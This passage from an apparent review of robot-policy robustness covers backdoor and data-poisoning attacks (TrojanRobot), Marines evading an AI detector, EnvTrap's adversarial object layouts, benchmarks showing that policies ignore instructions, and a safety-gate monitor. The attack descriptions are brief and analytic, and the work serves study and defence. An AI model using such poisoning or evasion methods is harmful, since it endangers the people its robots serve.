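The deceiver's role affects how the robot should respond. It can safely ignore orders from a bystander, who has no authority over it, but it should still pay attention to a bystander's warning about broken glass. The robot's operator may not own the space it works in. A hotel manager can legitimately put up a sign that closes a corridor to another company's delivery robot, but putting a "wet floor" sign on a dry floor to keep robots away is deception. The robot still can't routinely ignore wet floor signs, because most of them are true.

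Operators are harder to guard against because the robot is supposed to follow their instructions. An operator might tell the robot that the tablets are sweets to get around a rule against handling medicine. The section on misleading instructions from operators covers the experiments on this.

A supplier can plant a backdoor in a robot's policy before the robot is switched on. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes how a policy with a backdoor behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. It distinguishes attackers who interfere with the training process from those who can only poison the data. Poisoning the data deceives the system because it learns from false lessons, while interfering with the training process is closer to surgery. TrojanRobot, a data-poisoning attack, used a visual trigger, and its developers tested it both in simulation and on a real robot arm.

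Liu, Guo and colleagues found that attack studies concentrate on perception and on the interfaces that turn decisions into actions. Memory and communication between robots get much less attention, although a robot with a long memory could act on something false that a visitor told it the day before. The team warns that paper counts reflect researchers' interest and are a poor guide to how often such attacks happen.

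### Marines, a cardboard box and a fir tree

A well-known story of people outwitting a detection system comes from Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. The story is now dated, and Scharre heard it second-hand from Phil Root of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* and PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* both repeat it from the book. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023.

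DARPA wanted a system that could detect people approaching a squad. Marines walked around in front of it for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to reach the robot and touch it without being noticed. The system detected none of the eight Marines who took part. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling audibly, and one approached behind a stripped fir tree. The articles don't describe what the other three did. According to Root, the system had learned to detect people walking, but not people somersaulting, hiding in boxes or dressed as trees. Neither article gives a detection rate for people who walked up normally that day, so it is unclear how well the system worked otherwise.

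All three tricks meet the definition, assuming that the system would have detected the same Marines walking. The Marines intended to mislead it, and it stayed silent, which it should do only when nobody is coming. The fir tree is the clearest case, because the Marine supplied false evidence. The box only hid the Marines, but an alarm that can only sound or stay silent cannot report that it is unsure, so anyone who hides from it produces a false all-clear. Soldiers relying on that silence would have had a false belief in the ordinary sense, and the Marines would have deceived them through the machine.

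The somersaults are a stranger case because they hid very little. Root thought a human would easily have seen through all these tricks. The Marines had found and exploited a gap in the training data. The system would presumably also have failed if a child had somersaulted past for fun, with no deceiver involved. That would rarely happen by chance, but an intruder who knows that somersaulting works can do it every time, so a failure that is rare in ordinary use can become very common once somebody is looking for it.

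### A dangerous layout that nobody arranged

Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EnvTrap*, studied an attacker who only moves objects that are already in the room. They give the example of a robot told to clear a desk on which one object holds up a heavier one. If the robot removes the lower object, the heavy one falls. The cameras show the scene as it is, and the instruction is honest. An attack succeeds if the same policy $\pi$ and instruction $I$ cause no hazard in the safe layout and a hazard in the altered one:

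$$h(Y(\pi, I, E_{\text{safe}})) = 0, \qquad h(Y(\pi, I, E_{\text{trap}})) = 1$$

$Y$ is the outcome, $E$ is the layout, and $h$ is 1 if the outcome is hazardous. In a third layout, the heavy object stands beside its former support. This layout looks about as unusual as the dangerous one but is harmless, so it helps show whether a policy fails because of the dangerous relation or just because something has moved.

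This counts as deception by Mitchell's test even though everything in view is true, because objects on a desk are usually safe for the robot to pick up and the attacker exploits this. A person looking at the desk would probably see the danger, so the layout could deceive the robot without deceiving a human.

Now suppose a child piled things up that way without meaning any harm. The images, the robot's action and the damage could all be identical, but nobody deceived the robot, so it has only made an error. In terms of situational awareness, projection failed in both versions. A robot that could predict the fall would be safe in either, without working out who built the pile.

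### A sincere operator and a true sign

Suppose a robot's owner misreads the date on a packet of tablets and tells the robot that they have expired, so the robot throws them away. Some philosophers would accept that the owner deceived the robot by mistake, but many reserve "deceive" for intentional acts and would say that the owner misled it. The second usage is more helpful here because it separates an attack from a mistake. The owner's intent makes no difference to what the robot should do. The owner decides whether to keep the tablets but can be wrong about the date, so a robot that could read the packet would have reason to query the claim whether the owner was lying or mistaken.

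The owner may also be repeating someone else's lie. If the visitor told the owner that the tablets had expired, the owner is sincere and the visitor has deceived both the owner and the robot. The robot still receives the false statement as an instruction from its legitimate operator, so it would not detect the lie by checking who is speaking.

A true sign can cause the same damage. Suppose the paper on the table reads "do not throw everything away", and the glass covers the first two words. The note states the owner's wishes correctly, but the robot sees and acts on only "throw everything away". The visitor has deceived the robot if they covered those two words on purpose, but nobody has if the owner put the glass there without thinking. The camera image would be the same in both cases, so an investigator would need earlier footage to see who moved the glass.

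## Performing a task and understanding it

A glass covering two words of a note can mislead the robot because its actions depend on some cues and not on others. An observer can't tell which cues matter by watching it clear the table correctly. If it takes the plates to the sink and leaves the tablets alone, it may be responding to the tablets being medicine, or it may have learned to pick up only things that are round and white.

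In his 2017 essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes the mistake of confusing performance with competence. If a person says that a photo shows people playing frisbee in a park, listeners assume that the person also knows what shape a frisbee is, roughly how far someone can throw one and whether it is edible. The captioning programs of the time could produce the same sentence but could not answer any of those questions. Current vision-language models readily answer them, but it is still easy to make the same mistake about a robot built on such a model, because the robot's arm may not use what the model can describe.

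The philosopher Daniel Dennett instead separated competence from comprehension. Termites build ventilated mounds although no termite has a plan of the mound, and Dennett thought that most of nature works this way. He also held that comprehension comes in degrees and consists of many smaller competences. His "competence" is close to what Brooks calls "performance". For robots, the useful distinction is between completing a task under the conditions tested and acting on the facts that make the action right.

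Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, is the classic case of performing a task without understanding it. He answered sums by tapping his hoof, and a commission that examined him in 1904 correctly found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people question Hans without knowing the answers themselves, or from where he couldn't see them, and the horse mostly failed. Hans had been responding to a tiny head movement that questioners made without realising it when his taps reached the right number. He could have gone on giving correct answers for years, because until Pfungst's tests the questioner had always known the answer.

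### Changing the facts that matter

Testers can do the same with a robot. A policy that understands its task should change its action when a relevant fact changes, but not when an irrelevant one does. The full and empty strips of tablets described earlier test whether the robot responds to a relevant change. To test whether it ignores an irrelevant one, a tester might swap a white tablecloth for a blue one.

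Testers often change the instruction and the scene separately, so it helps to write the policy as a function $\pi(o, \ell)$ of an observation $o$ and an instruction $\ell$. Suppose that it gets the original task right. It should then satisfy

$$a^*(w',\ell') \neq a^*(w,\ell)\ \Rightarrow\ \pi(o',\ell') = a^*(w',\ell')$$

$$a^*(w',\ell') = a^*(w,\ell)\ \Rightarrow\ \pi(o',\ell') = \pi(o,\ell)$$

where $w$ is the true state of the scene, $a^*$ is the right action, and the primes mark the altered version. The equals sign compares what the robot gets done. The path of the arm can differ, because picking up the same plate from a new spot takes a different movement.

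Both conditions are necessary. A robot that goes through the same motions whatever happens meets the second condition and can look robust. The tester also has to decide which facts are relevant, so the result depends partly on the tester's judgement, as it does in Endsley's freeze test.

### The missing salad dressing

One of the simulated tasks in LIBERO is "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-PRO, an altered version of the benchmark, and tested policies that do well on such tasks by changing one thing about the tasks at a time.

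| Change | What the task now calls for | What the policy did |
|---|---|---|
| A can of alphabet soup stands where the dressing was | Leaving the soup alone | Grasped the soup |
| The dressing is gone | Stopping, or looking elsewhere | Closed the gripper on air at the usual spot |
| The target stands somewhere else | Reaching for the new spot | Reached for the old spot |
| The instruction is a string of random letters | Unclear | Made nearly the same movement as before |

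The first three changes are relevant, and the policy ignored all of them. The soup example is the most informative because the robot grasped an object in plain view, so its cameras and gripper were working, but its choice of object had nothing to do with the words "salad dressing". Zhou and colleagues present these as illustrated examples and don't count how often each one happened.

A larger test measured the success rates of three models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, over 50 attempts at each task. Some variations changed only details irrelevant to the task, such as an object's colour, the wording of the instruction or the background. Others moved the objects or altered the task itself. When the objects moved, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell from more than 90% on standard LIBERO to zero, while π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on the LIBERO-Goal tasks. All three did almost as badly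 when the task changed. The models also couldn't combine what they had learned. One policy could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when the instruction asked for both.

Paraphrases and new colours, by contrast, had little effect on performance, which shows why a tester needs both conditions. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) point out in *RageVLA* that OpenVLA has an overall LIBERO-PRO score of 0.52 although it solves none of the tests with moved objects or changed tasks. Its score comes mostly from tests that a robot can pass by repeating the same actions despite the changes.

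In one LIBERO-PRO test, OpenVLA and π0 fail once the target is more than 0.2 "units" from its usual position, a distance Singh and Kanjilal worked out to be about 14 cm. When they ran the same test on π0.5, it succeeded in about 60% of attempts at 14 cm, about 10% at 28 cm and none at 35 cm. Some of the largest shifts put an object out of reach or moved the basket off the table, so no policy could have succeeded in those attempts.

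The near-zero scores on changed tasks are less reliable. LIBERO-PRO's software normally reads the instruction from a file name, which stays the same when the task changes. Unless testers work around this, the robot receives the old instruction while the program checks for the new goal, so a robot that follows its instruction will fail. Singh and Kanjilal could not establish which published scores this affects. They cite an independent re-run, posted in an online discussion and not peer-reviewed, in which π0.5 scored 26% on changed tasks when it received the new instruction, compared with the published 1%. That is still far below its scores in the high nineties on the original tasks.

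### Does the robot use the instruction?

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background and image noise. Some models' success rates fell from about 95% to below 30%. For example, π0 dropped from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moved and to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose, although the robot's goal was the same in both cases.

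Rewording the instruction caused the second-smallest average drop. To explain this, Fei and colleagues considered whether the models were good at language, picked out a few keywords, or barely used the instruction at all. To find out, they ran OpenVLA-OFT, a faster and more accurate version of OpenVLA, with no instruction. Its success rate hardly changed on one group of tasks and fell significantly only on the longest tasks. When they changed the target within the same scene, for example from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce, success dropped almost to zero, and the robot tended to go for the original object.

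The models use their cameras, since their success rate fell to nearly zero when every image was blacked out. Several models performed well with extra objects on the table but much worse when the target moved. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies rely more on the target's usual location than on what the target is.

Most LIBERO scenes come with a single task, so a policy can usually infer the task from the image alone. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) removed this shortcut by writing new instructions for existing scenes without changing how the scenes looked. They checked in the simulator that the robot could physically carry out each instruction. If a scene has $k$ equally frequent tasks, a policy that ignores language can succeed in at most $1/k$ of attempts. Hou and Zhao tested π0.5 on 40 original tasks and 59 altered ones, running each task 20 times.

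| What changed in the instruction | Altered tasks | Success of π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original tasks) | – | 93.8% |
| Object to pick up | 38 | 29.3% |
| Place to put it | 13 | 0% |
| Description of which bowl is meant | 5 | 11.0% |
| Moving a bowl replaced by opening a drawer | 3 | 31.7% |
| All altered tasks | 59 | 21.4% |

When the instruction said "stove" where training had said "plate", the robot never put the bowl on the stove in 100 attempts. The result was the same for every other change of destination, with no successes in 260 attempts. When the instruction named a different object, the success rate ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the task, so object names had some influence in some scenes.

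This is the best evidence here about the use of language, because the camera images are identical and only a relevant fact differs. It also fits a result from a physical robot arm. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on pairs of a movement and an object, such as rotating a carrot and moving a banana back by 5 cm, and then swapped the pairs. Told to rotate the banana, the robot usually went to the banana and moved it back, so the instruction affected which object it went to but had little effect on the movement it made. Its average score fell from 95.8% on familiar pairs to 38.2% on swapped ones. Approaching the right object earned one of three points, so a robot that did nothing else correctly would still score about 33%.

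### Two per cent

A likely cause is the training data. Hou and Zhao cite a finding that fewer than 2% of the instructions in such data are linguistically unique. The figure comes from *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, 2026), which counts the different wordings in each dataset. LIBERO has 112 different wordings among about 6,500 instructions, or 1.72%. The data for RT-1 have 577 among more than 3.7 million and use only 49 different words. In ALFRED, a set of household instructions written with more attention to language, the share is about 80%.

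The percentage of unique instructions is a poor measure of how many different tasks the robot has practised, because researchers record many demonstrations of each task and attach the same sentence to all of them. LIBERO has 50 demonstrations per task, so its percentage could hardly exceed 2% unless somebody reworded the sentence between recordings. The vocabulary of 49 words is a better measure of how narrow the RT-1 data are. Negation is also rare, appearing in fewer than 1% of the instructions in each dataset. A household robot's training may therefore have contained almost nothing like the ordinary request "Clear the table, but don't touch the tablets."

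Wanna and colleagues describe the data and do not show that repetition causes the failures. There is a plausible mechanism, however. Suppose that in the demonstrations $D$ the scene always settles the instruction, so that $\ell = g(o)$ for some function $g$. Then for every example in $D$,

$$\pi(o,\ell) = \pi(o, g(o)) = \tilde{\pi}(o)$$

so a policy $\tilde{\pi}$ that never looks at the instruction can match the demonstrations just as closely as one that does. Behavioural cloning rewards only that match and gives the network no reason to prefer the policy that reads.

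The wording of an instruction can still affect these models. In LIBERO-MOR, Chen and colleagues added one to three distracting clauses to an instruction and left the original wording in place. Even a single extra clause nearly eliminated success for OpenVLA-OFT and one other model. The other five models kept roughly 60% to 73% of their normal success. An added clause couldn't harm a policy that made no use of its instruction, yet OpenVLA-OFT did well on some tasks with a blank instruction. Perhaps the text has little influence when it is familiar or missing, but disrupts the network when it is unfamiliar. *Task Robustness* offers a compatible explanation.

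*Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (2026) argues that data with little variety in wording may make policies too sensitive to how someone phrases a request. To address this, it uses a vision-language model to write several alternative instructions for each recording, based on the recording's first image.

The rest of LIBERO-MOR bears less directly on understanding. Chen and colleagues tested seven models under 22 disturbances, each at three strengths. Success rates fell from 79–97% in normal conditions to 40–63%. Covering part of the camera image did the most damage on average, and heavy motion blur left some models almost unable to complete tasks. These results matter to anyone who wants to use such a robot, but people also make mistakes when they can't see clearly. In Pew's terms, blur and covered images reduce the attainable awareness, so failing under them is weak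 evidence about what the robot does with the information it has.

### From failure to "no understanding"

Zhou and colleagues conclude that scores above 90% on LIBERO largely reflect rote memorisation rather than real comprehension of the instructions. This follows only if a policy that understood its task would pass tests like these, and if the failures come from the policies themselves rather than from how they were scored or the particular tasks used to tune them.

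People who understand a task can fail such tests too. Someone who has rearranged the kitchen may still reach for the old cutlery drawer weeks later, and a commuter who means to stop at the chemist may drive straight home. The psychologist James Reason had volunteers keep diaries of slips like these. Such a slip shows only that the person didn't use what they knew at that moment.

Habit doesn't explain the robots' results very well, though. A person who reaches for a bottle and grasps nothing notices and looks for it. In Zhou and colleagues' example, the robot carried on even though it received new images throughout the attempt. People also slip only occasionally, whereas π0.5 failed in all 260 attempts with a new destination, despite being given the instruction each time.

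The random letters are weaker evidence than the soup and the stove because it isn't obvious what a robot should do with them. A barista who can't make out a regular's order may reasonably make the usual, and in a scene with only one task, that task is a good guess. Most policies also can't reply that they didn't understand. With both the soup and the stove, the right action was clear, or at least it was clear what the robot shouldn't do.

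A more serious objection is that the models in these tests were fine-tuned on LIBERO's demonstrations, which show each task in almost the same layout. Tsagkas and colleagues used even less data, with 16 demonstrations for each of two pairs at a time. A different tuning set might have produced a policy that follows instructions, so the results don't establish what vision-language-action models in general can learn. The tuning explains how the policies came to ignore the stove, but anyone who buys one of these tuned models still gets that behavior.

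The tuned π0.5 made almost no use of the words for destinations, some use of the words for objects, and little use of the words for movements when each object had been paired with only one movement. These results support only a narrower conclusion than "no understanding", and they fit Dennett's view that comprehension is made of parts and comes in degrees. The narrower conclusion is also more useful to engineers, who can work on a specific weakness, such as the model's use of destination words.

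### Better scores from later models

Newer models do much better on some of these tests. Tsagkas and colleagues cite another team's finding that π0.5 scored 84.6% overall on LIBERO-Plus. The table shows π0.5's scores beside those Fei and colleagues measured for two earlier models.

| Kind of change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Camera viewpoint | 15.8% | 59.7% | 72.0% |
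| Robot's starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% | 76.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% | 86.5% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 96.1% |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% | 95.2% |
| Sensor noise | 79.4% | 76.7% | 86.7% |
| Layout of the objects | 70.4% | 77.1% | 86.0% |

Unlike older VLAs, π0.5 copes well when the camera moves, but it scored only 21.4% on Hou and Zhao's altered instructions. The two results are compatible because nearly all the changes in the table leave the robot's goal the same. By the test above, π0.5 is now good at keeping its action when an irrelevant fact changes, but still poor at changing its action when the instruction changes.

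Singh and Kanjilal built a small model, RageVLA, that also improves on the harder half. It has less than a tenth of π0.5's parameters but scores 0.72 on LIBERO-PRO, against 0.53 for π0.5. They generated more than 130,000 new demonstrations in simulation by moving and rotating the objects, setting tasks in other rooms and rewording every instruction. They also gave the policy an explicit list of the objects in view and their positions. On changed tasks, RageVLA averages 0.52, twice the 0.26 that π0.5 reached in the re-run with the correct instructions.

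They then checked whether the policy uses the list. They left the camera images correct but gave each object on the list another object's position. Success fell from 0.965 to 0.215, even in the original layouts, where repeating a memorised movement would have worked. This shows that where the robot reaches depends on where the software locates things. End-to-end policies make this kind of intervention difficult.

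Practice and understanding partly overlap, since people also learn what matters in a task by meeting it in many forms. But if RageVLA has learned something general about its tasks, it should also cope with changes that its training did not cover. Singh and Kanjilal varied positions, surroundings and wording in training, but not the colour or texture of objects. On the longest tasks, RageVLA scores 0.45 when the objects look different, while π0.5 scores 0.92. RageVLA's robustness seems to depend on what its developers varied. They also say that it doesn't understand goals outside its training. All the results come from simulation.

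Hou and Zhao found much the same when they gave π0.5 extra demonstrations. After training on one altered task, its success on that task rose from under 4% to 90%, which they attributed to memorisation. After training on 16 altered tasks together with the 40 original ones, it scored 20.4% on the full set of 59, slightly less than before the extra training, so it had not learned from those 16 to use the instruction in the other tasks.

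Wider data cannot be the whole story, however. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, changed what a policy learns from the same recordings. Besides copying the demonstrated actions, the network had to predict features of a camera image from slightly later in the recording. With the architecture and other training settings fixed, success on a sample of LIBERO-Plus rose from 77.0% to 81.1%. So a policy can become more robust without seeing more scenes, perhaps because predicting the next image forces it to keep track of things that copying doesn't. The gain is modest, and most of LIBERO-Plus concerns irrelevant changes, so it isn't evidence that the policy follows new instructions any better. (The section on the side effects of an action covers policies that keep the same action when a layout becomes dangerous.)

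For now, wider training explains most of the improvement. Evidence against this explanation would be a policy that puts the bowl on the stove after learning the word "stove" only from tasks in which the stove was not the destination.

### Would passing be enough?

Even if a robot passed for every relevant and irrelevant change anyone could think of, the philosopher John Searle would still have denied that it understood anything. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines himself locked in a room, following rules in English for matching Chinese characters with other Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions and get back excellent answers, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he does everything a computer running the program would do, he concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

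One objection Searle discusses is the "robot reply". Its proponents accept that a program in a box may understand nothing, but argue that a program in a robot, with cameras to see and arms to act, would be different. Searle answers by imagining the room inside the robot, with himself still in it. Some of the characters that reach him now come from a camera, and some that he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this. He is still only matching shapes by rule, so he sees neither the table nor the tablets. He adds that people who make this reply give up part of the view they are defending, because they admit that handling symbols is not enough without a causal connection to the world.

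The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad took that connection more seriously. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he compares a system that has only symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more characters the learner can't read. Since some words must get their meaning another way, Harnad proposed that a system could ground basic words in its ability to pick out the things they refer to through its senses, and build other words from those. A system with grounded words for "horse" and "stripes" could then recognise its first zebra from the description "a horse with stripes". He also thought Searle's answer failed for a robot's sensors, because turning light into signals is a physical process that a man following rules in a room does not carry out.

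Learned policies are in some ways closer to Harnad's proposal than to Searle's room, since they learn directly from images and movements. Having a camera isn't enough to ground a word, though. On the evidence above, "banana" was grounded for π0.5 in the sense that it led the arm to the banana, but "stove", as a place to put a bowl, was not grounded, even though the stove was in full view. The two-part test can therefore serve as a practical check of whether a particular word is grounded for a particular robot.

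No test of behaviour can refute Searle's argument, because the argument already assumes perfect behaviour. Harnad also allowed that a fully grounded robot might still have no mind, and that an outside observer could never be certain either way. If "understanding" means consciously grasping what words mean, passing a behavioural test is not enough to show it.

The owner of the tablets needs only that the robot's action depend on whether the strip holds medicine, whether the operator wants it kept and what the instruction says, including in rooms not used for training. A finite set of trials gives only limited support for the claim that it does (discussed in the section on what test results show), because a robot that merely stored the right response to every test case would also pass. Evidence from inside the system helps rule this out, as when Singh and Kanjilal shuffled the positions and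 the arm followed the new positions.

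## Foreseeing the side effects of an action

A robot can respond to every object it has been told about and still do harm, because its movement may affect other things nearby. When the robot at the table pulls out the sheet of paper, it tips the glass over the tablets, even though all three objects are in plain view. To avoid this, the robot needs projection, the third of Endsley's levels of situational awareness.

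### The battery and the bomb

*Cognitive Wheels* (Dennett, 1984) illustrates the difficulty of foreseeing side effects with a fable. A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out before the bomb goes off. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has this fact in memory but does not work out that pulling the wagon will also move the bomb.

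The designers then build a robot that deduces the consequences of its plans. It has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is working on another useless proof, when the bomb explodes. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it is still outside the room, working through thousands of irrelevant ones in order to ignore them, when the bomb explodes again.

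This is the frame problem, which began as a technical problem in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes it as the challenge of representing what an action changes without also having to write down everything it obviously leaves alone. A program that reasons in logic can't assume that the walls keep their colour unless some rule implies it. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, a programmer might need nearly 100,000 such rules. In 1991 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter proposed a much shorter method, with one rule for each kind of fact $F$:

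$$F(\text{do}(a,s)) \leftrightarrow \gamma_F^+(a,s) \lor \big(F(s) \land \neg\gamma_F^-(a,s)\big)$$

Here $\text{do}(a,s)$ is the situation after action $a$ in situation $s$, $\gamma_F^+$ lists the conditions under which the action makes $F$ true, and $\gamma_F^-$ lists those under which it makes $F$ false. So a fact holds after an action if the action made it true, or if it was already true and the action didn't change it. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry described the technical problem as largely solved.

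Reiter's rule alone would not have saved R1. A programmer would also have had to write that an object leaves a room when whatever it is standing on leaves. Researchers call handling such indirect effects the ramification problem, and actions in a home have many of them. The philosopher Eric Lormand's overview, *Frame Problem*, attributes to John Haugeland the broader question of how anyone keeps track of the side effects that matter without constantly checking for them.

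A policy trained on demonstrations avoids the delays of the second and third robots because it doesn't list consequences. But it may well repeat R1's mistake unless its training happened to favour lifting the glass first.

### Three versions of the same scene

EnvTrap, Liu and colleagues' November 2026 preprint on attackers who only rearrange objects, tests for this mistake. It has 143 scene templates in seven categories. In some, the robot removes a book that holds up something heavier, opens a microwave door into a nearby object, or reaches through an obstacle. Others involve carrying a cup too fast, gripping a bottle too shallowly, or putting plastic in a hot pan or a running microwave. The first three are the clearest tests of foresight. A shallow grip is a fault in how the robot carries out the action, and a robot could avoid the hot pan just by learning never to put plastic in one.

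Each template has a safe layout, a trap and a null-trap, all with the same objects. To make a trap, the software moves objects other than the target by up to half a metre. Liu and colleagues then check that the trap stays stable for 30 simulated seconds if the robot does nothing, and that the intended action causes a hazard in the trap but not in the other two layouts. Five volunteers must also agree that the scene looks plausible.

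In the null-trap, the heavy object stands harmlessly beside the book, at the same average distance from the other objects as in the trap. This control separates a failure to anticipate the fall from clumsiness in an unfamiliar scene, since only failing to anticipate the fall should cause many more hazards in the trap than in the null-trap.

### Success in one layout, accidents in another

Liu and colleagues tested four VLAs, a smaller imitation policy called ACT, and two systems built on world models, Cosmos Policy and DreamZero. The table shows the results for π0 and the average for all seven.

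| Measure | π0 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Safe scenes completed without a hazard | 95.7% | 85.9% |
| Trap scenes in which the robot caused a hazard | 92.9% | 83.6% |
| Null-trap scenes in which it caused a hazard | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Actions identical in the safe and trap scenes | 90.0% | 86.1% |
| Pairs with success in the safe scene and a hazard in the trap | 87.1% | 69.5% |

The five policies without world models caused hazards in 83.4% of traps on average. All seven models identified the target object in every scene, so misidentifying it doesn't explain the failures. This doesn't show whether they also detected the heavy object on top of it.

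DreamZero caused a hazard in 86.4% of traps and Cosmos Policy in 81.4%, although both can predict what a scene will look like next. One reason may be that Liu and colleagues adapted them to the simulator with at most 200 scenes, all of them safe. Another may be that, as Sifakis argued, predicting that an object will fall doesn't change what the system does unless some part of the software treats the fall as something to avoid.

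On physical robots, π0, OpenVLA and a third VLA, RDT, attempted one task from each category, 20 times per layout. Together they completed 59.0% of safe scenes and caused hazards in 82.4% of traps and 1.2% of null-traps. Hazards in traps were more common than completed tasks in safe scenes, presumably because a robot can topple a pile without clearing it completely. The physical robots were clumsier than the simulated ones, so the low null-trap figure matters more here than in simulation, and it suggests that clumsiness alone rarely caused an accident.

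People find these hazards easy to recognise. Ten volunteers each looked at images of 15 traps and 15 safe scenes, read the instruction, and judged whether the action would be hazardous. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on traps and on safe scenes, was 95.7%, and a majority vote was right about all 30 scenes. But unlike the robots, the volunteers had been asked to look for danger. They also saw no null-traps, so someone who called every odd-looking pile dangerous could have scored well.

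### How much weight the numbers can bear

EnvTrap is a new preprint, and its main results come without confidence intervals. Liu and colleagues say they ran the VLAs from released checkpoints, meaning trained weights that the developers had made available, but one of the four is RT-2, whose weights Google appears never to have made public. They also report training RT-2 on new tasks in a later experiment, which would require the weights or a substitute for them. Leaving RT-2 out barely changes the average hazard rate, which becomes about 84%, but the discrepancy makes it harder to know what the team ran.

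The success rates in safe scenes are also surprisingly high for released checkpoints. In LIBERO-Plus, π0 usually failed once the camera had moved, but in this preprint it completed 95.7% of tasks in a different set of simulated scenes. The preprint's text gives the difference in hazard rates between trap and safe scenes as 53 to 77 percentage points, while its numbers for π0 imply a difference of at least 88. Liu and colleagues have published their code and data, so other researchers can check these points. Until they do, the pattern across layouts deserves more confidence than the exact percentages.

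Liu and colleagues built every trap so that the obvious action would be dangerous. Such layouts are presumably rare unless someone arranges them, so the 92.9% figure doesn't estimate how often π0 would cause an accident in a home. SafeVLA-Bench uses less contrived scenes and checks recordings of simulated robots against safety rules. On this benchmark, according to the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), tabletop policies with success rates above 90% were unsafe in 18–28% of episodes. The rules cover different kinds of harm from the traps, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the 92.9%, but they suggest that a high success rate can hide unsafe behaviour even when there is no attacker.

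### A second model that checks the action

Liu and colleagues also built a safety gate. Before the robot takes an action it can't undo, the gate sends the current camera image and a description of the action to a second model, which predicts whether the result will be hazardous. If so, the gate blocks the action and the robot must plan again. The second model is Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model that the team trained further on EnvTrap scenes labelled with their consequences. Each check takes about 160 to 170 milliseconds.

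In simulation, the gate reduced the average hazard rate in traps across the five policies by 76.3 percentage points, from 83.4% to about 7%. The success rate in safe scenes fell from about 87% to 82%. For π0, the hazard rate fell from 92.9% to 4.3%, and the success rate from 95.7% to 86.4%. Hazards were only slightly more common on templates left out of the gate's training.

Those templates still belonged to the same seven categories. For a harder test, GPT-5 invented new hazards without access to EnvTrap's categories or training data. The team kept two of them, a drawer that dislodges an object when it opens and a door that swings into an object. The gate reduced hazards from 84.2% to 24.2% but lowered safe-scene success by 7.5 points. So it caught many hazards it had not been trained on, though the swinging door closely resembles the microwave door in EnvTrap.

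On physical robots, the gate reduced hazards from 82.4% to 19.5% with almost no change in overall success. It was weakest when an obstacle stood between the arm and the target, with hazards remaining in 35–50% of trials, depending on the policy. The team tested the gated robots in safe scenes and traps but not in null-traps, so it is unclear whether the gate would also needlessly stop a physical robot from clearing a desk that was untidy in an unusual but harmless way.

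Whether the gate is worth using depends on how common traps are. Suppose one desk in a thousand is dangerous to clear. Based on the simulated results for π0, the gate would prevent about 0.9 accidents per thousand jobs and cause about 93 additional failures, or roughly one accident prevented for every 105 jobs left undone. That may be worthwhile if the accident is a pan falling on a child, but not if it is a book falling on the carpet. The ratio improves quickly if somebody is setting traps on purpose, because traps are then more common.

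Blocking an action also leaves the desk uncleared. The safe way to finish is to lift off the heavy object first, and Liu and colleagues don't measure how often the gated robots do this in traps. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) makes the same criticism of systems that only halt, since household risks often arise while a robot is carrying out an innocent request and the robot needs to remove the risk and carry on. A benchmark called IS-Bench tests this with 388 risks in 161 simulated household scenarios. The review *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that prompting models to reason about safety made them safer in IS-Bench but reduced the number of tasks they completed. (The section on misleading instructions from operators covers checks on the plans of a planner that someone has tampered with.)

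The gate deals with the frame problem in a limited way. It runs a single check on each action instead of listing the consequences, and the result depends on what the second model has learned to associate with harm. This is close to the constant checking that Haugeland hoped to avoid, but each check takes a sixth of a second, which is probably fast enough for a robot.

### Missing knowledge or a missing objective

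Liu and colleagues interpret the accidents as a deficit in physical reasoning. The accidents alone can't establish this, because a policy trained by imitation has no objective that penalises harm. To see why, suppose that a policy chose its action as follows:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'}\big[\,U(o,a') - \lambda\,\hat{p}(h \mid o,a')\,\big]$$

$U$ measures how well an action serves the task, $\hat{p}$ is the predicted probability of a hazard $h$, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to avoiding it. The policy will remove the book if it fails to predict the fall, or if it predicts the fall perfectly but $\lambda$ is zero. Real policies don't calculate this formula, but when one removes the book, the cause is similarly ambiguous. Most policies learn to copy demonstrations in which removing a book is usually fine.

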